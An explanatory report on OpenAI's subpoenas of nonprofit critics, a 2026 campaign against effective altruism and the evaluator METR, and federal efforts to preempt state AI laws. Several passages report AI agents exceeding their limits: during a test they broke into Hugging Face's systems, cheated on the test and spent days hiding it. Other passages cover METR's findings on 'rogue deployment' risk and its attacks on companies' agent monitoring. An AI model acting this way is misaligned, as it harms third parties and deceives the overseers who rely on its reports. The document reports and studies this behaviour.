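Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. He sued over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, claiming it had tricked him into donating about $45 million by promising to stay a nonprofit, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid to buy the company. OpenAI filed counterclaims in April 2025, accusing him of harassing it.

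Many nonprofits also opposed the restructuring, mostly because they thought it would take money and control away from a charity. OpenAI's lawyers asked these groups about Musk and about Meta. Musk had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for help with the bid. The lawyers also asked for much more, and both Field and Michael Page describe many of the demands. Page is a former litigator and OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring with several of the groups. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes him at length.

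| Recipient | Its criticism of OpenAI | Documents demanded beyond links to Musk or Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Court brief and open letters about the restructuring | All funders; OpenAI's governance; SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report; an open letter with over 10,000 signatures | All funders; OpenAI's governance and investors |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Open letter against the restructuring | All funders; OpenAI's governance; SB 1047; AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring |
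| Ekō | Online campaign to keep OpenAI a nonprofit | All funders; OpenAI's governance |
| San Francisco Foundation | Appeal to the attorney general to protect the charity's assets | Anything connected with OpenAI's structure or governance |

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, also received subpoenas. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, received a personal subpoena in August, and FLI received its own on 2 October. The count of seven is a minimum because it includes only the groups that came forward.

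The subpoena to Encode is the best documented because OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published its nine requests. Five concern dealings with Musk, although two of these also cover FLI, Meta and Zuckerberg. A sixth concerns the takeover bid. In the other three, which aren't limited to Musk, OpenAI asked for the name of every Encode funder with the amount and date of each gift, everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance, and "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

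OpenAI served the subpoenas on individuals as well as organizations. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates Encode's subpoena to early August, when Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, also received one. A sheriff's deputy surprised Calvin by bringing it to his home during dinner. Kwon replied that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that this one had called ahead. On 19 August a process server knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma while he was in California. Johnston received two 15-page subpoenas by email.

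### The search for Musk's backing

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were secretly paying for its critics' campaigns. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

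The suspicion had some basis. Musk had disclosed under oath that he discussed financing for the bid with Zuckerberg, according to an OpenAI filing described in CTV News' *Musk sought Zuckerberg help for OpenAI bid, court filing shows*. Since he had tried to recruit one of OpenAI's rivals, he might also have recruited some of its critics. Even Mowshowitz, who calls the subpoenas "lawfare", didn't fault OpenAI for asking Encode about donations from Musk.

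But the recipients denied the connection to Musk, some of them before the subpoenas arrived. Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and that they had never spoken. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked only about Musk's money, he would have answered "man I wish". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI didn't have to take its critics' word for this, and a response to a subpoena is harder to fake than a remark at a meeting, but it could have settled the matter with a few narrow questions.

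Page pointed out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that three of the other recipients, The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had filed no brief in the case. They all opposed the restructuring, and all had publicly criticized Musk. Kwon more or less agreed about the opposition, saying that several organizations had run campaigns backing Musk's position, which raised questions about who was funding them. Both sides agree on how OpenAI chose its targets but disagree about whether opposing the restructuring was a good reason to suspect the groups of working with Musk.

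The request about SB 53 is harder to defend. Kwon said that lawyers usually start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that OpenAI hadn't opposed the bill but only suggested ways to harmonize it with other standards. According to Calvin, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to waive the bill's requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. OpenAI did such work, so the waiver would have covered it. Either way, a list of the legislators and former OpenAI employees Encode had talked to about the bill would have helped a company lobbying on it but been of little use against Musk.

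The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. The rest of the lawsuit makes this plausible. In July a judge complained that the two sides were over-litigating the case. Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a subpoena in person on a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a judge let them send it by Federal Express. But Lee also said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company treating nonprofits this way. Kwon's defense of the subpoenas shows that at least one senior executive approved of them afterwards, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI planned them as intimidation.

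Hostility to AI safety laws was therefore probably not the main cause. The San Francisco Foundation is a general charitable foundation, and Ekō campaigns against many kinds of companies. Even if nobody at OpenAI had minded SB 53, the company would still have been fighting Musk's lawsuit and protecting its restructuring, and it would probably still have subpoenaed most of the seven groups. The demands about SB 53 and SB 1047 best fit a backlash against AI safety policy.

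### What the judges decided

No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to hand over their documents. Calvin said Encode sent OpenAI a written objection and never got a reply. Kwon described the lawyers' exchanges as civil and said Encode had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI stopped responding after it received the objection. Kwon said discovery (the stage of a lawsuit in which the sides collect evidence) had closed by mid-October, with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

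The court limited OpenAI's wider inquiry. In August, a judge who had let the company investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening", as Field reports. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge ruled later that month that questions about the bid and Meta's part in it would have to wait. This weakened the basis for some of the requests to Encode, but it didn't settle whether OpenAI could ask for a list of donors or messages about SB 53.

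The lawsuit itself went to a jury on 14 May 2026, according to Law360.

### Dissent at OpenAI

The strongest public objection from inside OpenAI came from Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the full story on X in October. Achiam shared the post and wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking up. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and that OpenAI should take part in debates about regulation, but he warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

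Achiam compared the episode to an earlier crisis over agreements that discouraged departing employees from criticizing OpenAI. The company corrected that mistake quickly after a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, made it public, but this time Kwon defended the lawyers' actions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Achiam saw his post as necessary dissent because he thought abuses of power grow out of small choices that nobody challenges.

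Two people who had left OpenAI also objected. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of its safety work but criticized "intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company had known about the subpoenas.

### Legal bills, time and insurance

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A group with fewer contacts might have had to pay that itself. Grimmelmann said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover the nonprofits' legal fees.

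Nobody has published how many staff hours the groups lost. Encode had three full-time employees, so it would have lost a third of its working time whenever one of them was dealing with the subpoenas. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life, and it came during the last weeks of the campaign for SB 53.

Johnston's trouble getting insurance may have lasted longer. After the subpoenas he tried to insure against legal costs, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The others may have had different reasons, since a one-person group that investigates rich companies is a poor risk anyway. But without insurance, a second subpoena could cost The Midas Project more than the first, even if it came from someone other than OpenAI.

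The groups' sources also had reason to worry, because *The OpenAI Files* relied partly on confidential conversations with former employees, and full compliance would have given OpenAI a record of those conversations. As of October 2025, Johnston had avoided handing over everything. No source is known to have stopped talking to him, though a chilling effect would be hard to detect.

The subpoenas also drew attention away from the restructuring. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the press now had "a story about the subpoenas" instead of the one that mattered. Coverage peaked in mid-October, and OpenAI completed its restructuring later that month. The subpoenas probably had little effect on that outcome, which depended mainly on the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

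### Publicity and later activity

If OpenAI hoped to quiet its critics, it failed with the publicly known recipients. Calvin's post went viral, and The Midas Project, FLI and the San Francisco Foundation all discussed their subpoenas with Field on the record. Thousands of people who had never heard of Encode learned that it had helped pass a law OpenAI wanted to weaken. "In any case, it didn't work," Johnston wrote, though he thought it might have worked on someone a little less experienced. Recipients who were silenced wouldn't appear in the news coverage, so the coverage may make recipients look more resilient than they were.

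Johnston was still investigating the industry a year later, analyzing more than 10,000 posts about AI safety advocates in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). So the subpoenas hadn't driven him out of the field, but one article isn't enough to show whether his organization had more money or staff than before.

It is less clear how the other groups had fared by late 2026. FLI and the San Francisco Foundation were unlikely to shrink because of a legal bill, since they are much larger than Encode or The Midas Project. Any lasting damage would be easier to see in the small groups' tax filings, which report annual revenue. Those filings could also show whether donations rose after the publicity, but an increase would be hard to attribute to the subpoenas because public concern about AI rose sharply in September 2026, which probably helped many such groups raise money.

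The subpoenas may also have made nonprofits outside the dispute more cautious. In 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* listed the subpoenas among the things that had unsettled nonprofit and foundation leaders about OpenAI's charitable arm. The leaders also disliked the foundation's close ties to the business, which shared all but one of its board members, and its freedom to give away as little as it liked. Nonprofits that hope for a grant from the foundation have a reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI regardless of the subpoenas.

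## The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism and METR

OpenAI used subpoenas to demand that a few small nonprofits name their funders. In September 2026, officials, investors and commentators who opposed AI regulation attacked the funders and argued that effective altruists had paid for the public's alarm about AI.

A similar argument had appeared in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to EA, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention toward distant catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. The funding was public because Open Philanthropy published its grants, but it was much harder to show that a fellow had changed a bill.

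Any harm the 2026 campaign did to effective altruism's reputation added to earlier damage. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), the movement's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was convicted of fraud.

### From a resignation thread to the White House

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned and posted a thread on X warning about AI. By 25 September it had 173 million views, according to Johnston. Johnston also cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI had gained more public attention in a week than in the previous year.

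Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month. He asked AI companies to slow down together, and asked each of them to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so the evaluators could check whether the company kept its safety promises. He compared this to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, gave METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage to attack it.

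METR was already in the news over an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Two METR researchers investigated the incident with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organization, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

The administration responded to the calls for a slowdown within a week of Coxon's thread. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He also posted that such fears were a hoax like "Russiagate", his name for the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the White House shared. Emil Michael, whose memo had justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told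 Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner reports that Sacks, the former AI czar, called the organizations linked to EA the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

EA is an easy target for a Republican administration. In a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum, 70% of members leaned left, 75% were white and about 69% were male, and their average age was 32. Forlini points out that these figures make the movement easy to caricature as elitist. But the survey covers the whole movement, so it is poor evidence about any one organization. A donor's politics are also poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

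Newspapers and advocacy groups then took up the attack on METR. On 15 September, Barrabi (2026) wrote in the New York Post article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* that "woke elitists" would be protecting readers from AI and that the evaluators would come from METR, although Amodei had offered METR only as an example. Two days later, the Washington Examiner published Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The conservative Foundation for Freedom Online compared AI safety groups to a "censorship industry" in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026).

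The attacks continued for weeks. On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, published Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown.

### Who was posting the attacks

In a study for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston tried to find out who was behind the campaign on X. He used AI tools and keyword searches to gather more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling EA a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. People had made versions of these arguments for a long time, but all nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

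Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the administration. They included accounts connected with the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the All-In podcast, as well as two industry-affiliated political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston concluded that the attacks were largely a "concerted messaging campaign". He also found that some commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, such as Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", as did a few people on the left who dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

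The study is good evidence that industry figures took part and that the attacks rose suddenly, but weaker evidence of coordination. People who share an interest and read the same viral thread would also start posting on the same day, even without speaking to each other. Stronger evidence of coordination would be something such as a shared script, a payment, or a message asking people to post.

Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the attacks and then examined their ties, so he had no comparison group of similar accounts that stayed out of the argument. Investors and political operatives post about AI constantly, and they might be just as prominent in a sample of posts about data centers. Keyword searches also miss attacks with unexpected wording and pick up some neutral posts. Post counts measure how much effort people put into the attacks, but not whether anyone believed them.

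Johnston also has a stake in the answer. He founded The Midas Project, one of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed, and the campaign targeted groups much like his. He admits that many well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI and that they deserve skepticism too. He published the study only 17 days after Coxon's thread, so it can't show how long the rise in attacks lasted.

Wang also infers too much, but in the opposite direction. In July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter organizational support, and Wang traces their leaders and donors to EA. But advocacy groups often organize open letters, and a shared donor doesn't show that anyone planned the campaign before the Hugging Face incident. It also doesn't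 explain why 1,300 people with well-paid jobs at those companies agreed to sign.

### METR's ties to Anthropic and its investors

The claims about METR deserve more attention than the name-calling, because several of them are true. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI and wants legally binding oversight of AI companies, made the most careful case against METR's independence. METR has disclosed some of the ties.

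| Tie | What is known | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR says it takes no funding from leading AI companies | It also refuses donations made or directed by those companies' employees |
| Free use of models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it | METR says it uses this for evaluations, research and engineering |
| Grants | $10 million came from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that Coefficient Giving funded | The money reached METR indirectly |
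| Origins | METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded | METR became a separate nonprofit in December 2023 |
| Careers | Several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving, and an Anthropic employee joined METR around September 2026 | Few people outside the field have the skills to do this work |
| Personal life | Some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and share an office building with some of them | METR disclosed this itself |

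The main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, have invested in Anthropic. The donation rule on METR's *Why donate?* page excludes gifts from Anthropic's staff but not from its investors, whose fortunes also depend on the company.

Critics also raised a family tie to OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. If so, the investigator was not examining a spouse's organization, though there could still have been a conflict of interest if the couple already knew the appointment was coming.

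The most extreme claim came from the commentator Kevin Bass, who wrote in a post on X on 14 September that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass (2026) argued that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held Anthropic stock that had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He claimed that this fortune funds most AI safety organizations and that METR therefore can't let Anthropic fail.

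In the one grant that critics have traced, the money passed from investors in Anthropic to Coefficient Giving, then to RAND, and then to METR. Nobody has shown that anyone at Anthropic had a say at any step, so the word "payroll" is wrong. Gyges suspects the donors intended the money for METR all along but admits to having no proof. If the $10 million was part of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, it made up about a seventh of that total. METR could survive without it, although other donors may also hold Anthropic stock.

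A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. People seldom like to embarrass the source of their funding, even when it is three steps removed, and a donor with billions of dollars in Anthropic stock would lose money if an evaluator found the company's models unsafe to sell. This gives METR a reason to be lenient. But Bass accuses METR of exaggerating the danger, on the theory that fear helps advertise Anthropic's models and brings evaluators more work. If the funding could push METR toward either leniency or alarm, the claim that it biases METR is hard to test, because any finding would fit.

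METR's published findings don't look especially lenient. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). These findings don't rule out bias, since a friendly evaluator could publish moderate criticism and leave out the worst, but a company paying for a favorable evaluation would not want them.

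Gyges has two further objections that have nothing to do with friendships or EA. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom test models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR also has no legal power over Anthropic, which can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they would apply to almost any private evaluator.

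Attacks on the staff's politics are much less relevant. The Foundation for Freedom Online objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders. Whether or not that is true, it has no bearing on how many agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Why an accusation can work without being true

Two experiments from 2018 suggest that attacks like these can be effective. In *The Effect of Ad Hominem Attacks on the Evaluation of Claims Promoted by Scientists*, the psychologist Ralph Barnes and colleagues showed a series of scientific claims to 439 college students in the first experiment and 199 adults in the second. Each claim came with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist who made the claim, or both. Participants then reported their attitude toward the claim.

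Attacking the scientist could do as much damage as attacking the evidence. More surprisingly, alleging a conflict of interest could be as damaging as alleging fraud. Most researchers would consider fraud far worse, since a scientist with a conflict of interest may still have done the work honestly.

The result matters for METR because its critics mostly alleged conflicts of interest and didn't need to find a false number in any of its reports. But participants in the experiment judged short claims soon after reading the attack, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts for months. They also had little other evidence, whereas in the Hugging Face case OpenAI published its own technical report on what its agents had done. Readers who distrusted METR could still learn from OpenAI that the hack had happened.

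Not every attack on METR's independence is a fallacy. If a chemist with a conflict of interest reports a surprising result, other chemists can repeat the experiment, but outsiders usually can't repeat METR's tests because it works with unreleased models and confidential information. They have to trust the people who had access, so it is reasonable to ask who those people are and who funds them. Better disclosure would help, and Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results.

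### Public opinion after the attacks

In its first weeks, the campaign did not obviously make Americans less afraid of AI, if that was its aim. A Politico poll reported by Forlini on 23 September found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini adds that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks.

The attacks probably didn't cause that growth. Coxon's thread, the Hugging Face incident and the warnings from the companies' chief executives all reached the public at about the same time, and any of them could have raised people's fears. The campaign might have slowed the growth a little, if the figure would otherwise have been 70%. The poll also measured opinions about AI, not about the people who warn of it, and someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity while still thinking that effective altruists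 are cranks.

A poll on trust in EA or METR before and after the campaign would be more useful, but most Americans had probably never heard of METR before September. The opinions of a few hundred officials, executives and donors matter far more to an organization like METR than those of the public.

EA was also losing support among people who want AI slowed down. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued in November that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should take the lead. Bass and Barrabi made a similar charge, but Williams's complaint is that EA can't be relied on to stop the industry. Safety advocates had worried about EA's closeness to Anthropic for years, so if EA lost reputation with them, the backlash wasn't necessarily the cause.

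### METR's access, money and staff since September

Congress was still willing to hear from METR. On 30 September, about two weeks after the Pentagon's post, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face incident. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he stressed that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about AI systems.

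The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley of Missouri, is a Republican, so METR had not become unacceptable to the whole party. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. He was therefore one of the Republicans least likely to be put off by the campaign. His other witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had exposed the company's restrictive exit agreements, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models.

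METR also kept working with the companies. METR's *Updates* page lists these publications after the campaign began:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from before its release |
| 20 October | Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment in high-stakes settings |
| 22 October | Results of a three-week attempt, with a Redwood employee, to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents |
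| 5 November | Review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research |

The publication dates of METR's reports can mislead, because companies often grant the access months earlier. METR's October report describes OpenAI's monitoring system as of 21 July, before anyone had attacked METR over Amodei's essay. The report shows that OpenAI was still letting METR publish unflattering findings in October, but not that the company has granted it new access since the attacks began. The evidence about Anthropic is better, because METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research in October. Google and Meta gave METR access to their best internal models in the spring, and there is no public sign that either company has expanded or reduced that access since.

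Some journalists still treat such assessments as independent. On 5 November the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". The story, which Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), appears to refer to METR's October assessment.

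No donor is publicly known to have withdrawn a grant from METR. It helped that METR had announced the $71 million on 14 August, more than three weeks before Coxon resigned. That is about $2 million per employee, and more than four times the roughly $17 million METR received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that funds large projects (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). With this much money, METR could lose several donors before it had to dismiss anyone, so a fall in donations might not show in its work until 2027 or later.

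Coefficient Giving, the main funder under attack, has not become visibly more cautious. In October it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. That was nearly twice the total of its grants to Epoch in April 2025, March 2026 and July 2026. But large grants take months to arrange, so the foundation may have decided on this one before September.

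METR has little contract income to lose, since it doesn't charge the companies it evaluates. No resignations connected with the campaign have been publicly reported, and the only reported move around that time was from Anthropic to METR. Any harm to recruitment would be harder to see. A researcher who wants to work for a Republican administration one day might now hesitate to apply to METR, just as Burns's removal from CAISI might discourage people from joining Anthropic.

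The campaign may have done more damage to METR's chances of an official role. Curi reports that in September the companies and the White House were considering who should check AI systems, and that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies. Sriram Krishnan, by then a former White House adviser, suggested the programmer John Carmack for the job, and Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, but an evaluator paid by its clients has a more direct conflict of interest than METR does.

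Even so, it's hard to attribute the officials' doubts to the campaign. The ties were real, and officials could have learned of them from METR's own disclosures. The White House also preferred to let the industry police itself, whoever the evaluators were. "These people are not 12-year-olds," one official told Curi about the companies. By early December the government hadn't given the job to METR or to any of its rivals.

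## Federal attempts to block state AI laws

State laws regulating AI companies were an obstacle for White House officials who wanted the companies to police themselves. Since 2025, the administration and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to preempt those laws.

Federal preemption can restrict states more than repeal does. If California repealed SB 53, its legislature could pass the same law again a year later. A federal ceiling would take away that power and the power to pass future laws on the same subject. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers these future laws more important than the existing ones. He expects that as AI systems become more dangerous, states will be willing to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026. Future laws are also harder to defend, because parents may campaign to keep a law that already protects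 their children, but few people will campaign for a state's right to pass an unspecified law in 2029.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing", as Bullock puts it, though general laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied to AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

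Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the Senate vote made it look. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the chamber, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose. Late that year, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December.

### Lawsuits, broadband money and two regulators

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president can't cancel a state law, so the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also directed the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and, as far as federal law allowed, deny some federal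 broadband money to the states that had them.

Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants. A state with an existing law the administration disliked could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. The law would stay on the books unenforced, so a count of repealed laws would not include this loss.

The broadband money at stake was $21 billion, about half of a $42.45 billion program to extend internet access. Guidance on which states might lose their share was due on 11 March 2026, but five days earlier the head of the agency that runs the program postponed it to review the many comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). A state that doesn't know whether it will lose money may hold back from passing AI laws, though the threat becomes less believable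 the longer nobody carries it out.

On 20 March the White House published the recommendations to Congress that the order had also called for. It said states should not regulate the development of AI because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It also said states should not penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law, but could still enforce general child-protection laws, including against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

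The order also assigned tasks to two regulators. It told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This part of the order was the most relevant to SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law, but the commission regulates communications networks and may not have authority over AI developers.

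The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law. Under the order's theory, a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers is requiring deception, which federal law already prohibits. On 1 July, almost four months after the deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. Under the proposal, existing federal rules would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if the theory is correct, it would be hard to use against SB 53, because a company can publish a safety framework without changing its model's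 answers.

### The bills in the House

Congress, unlike the president, has the power to preempt state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page Great American AI Act, the draft bill that would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. It would have placed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not on laws about their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

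The draft offered much more in return for blocking state laws than the moratorium had. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report dangerous incidents and hire outside auditors. Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on to a preemption bill, Bullock reports. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the draft.

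Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also override a California law that requires summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. Bullock thinks judges would apply the draft more broadly. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which states weren't allowed to do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about how people use a chatbot might count as regulating development if the company could obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock is almost certain that the draft would override a Texas law against developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about the many state laws on chatbots and children.

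Days before Trahan released the draft, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) started an advertising campaign in her home state of Massachusetts. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The push for preemption led advocates to spend money and time fighting the draft, though Congress never voted on it.

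On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would exempt general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

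The bill's federal rules were stricter than California's in some ways. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days after a preliminary finding or for renewable 90-day periods after a final one. Nat Purser, who had been concerned about the June draft, called the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

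The bill's preemption clause covered a narrower subject but would last longer. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the clause had no expiration date and would take effect immediately, while the federal audit system would take years to set up. During those years, states couldn't impose new audit requirements.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protected people more than the bill did would survive. Earlier that month, voters had given Democrats control of the next House, so she had less need to compromise with Republicans, though she may also have been responding to months of criticism. Her office had not released the full text by 29 November.

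A federal law that set only minimum standards wouldn't block stricter future state laws, but judges might struggle to decide which laws are stricter. Reporting deadlines are easy to rank, but a state law that requires two audits a year by any accountant is harder to compare with a federal law that requires one by a licensed specialist.

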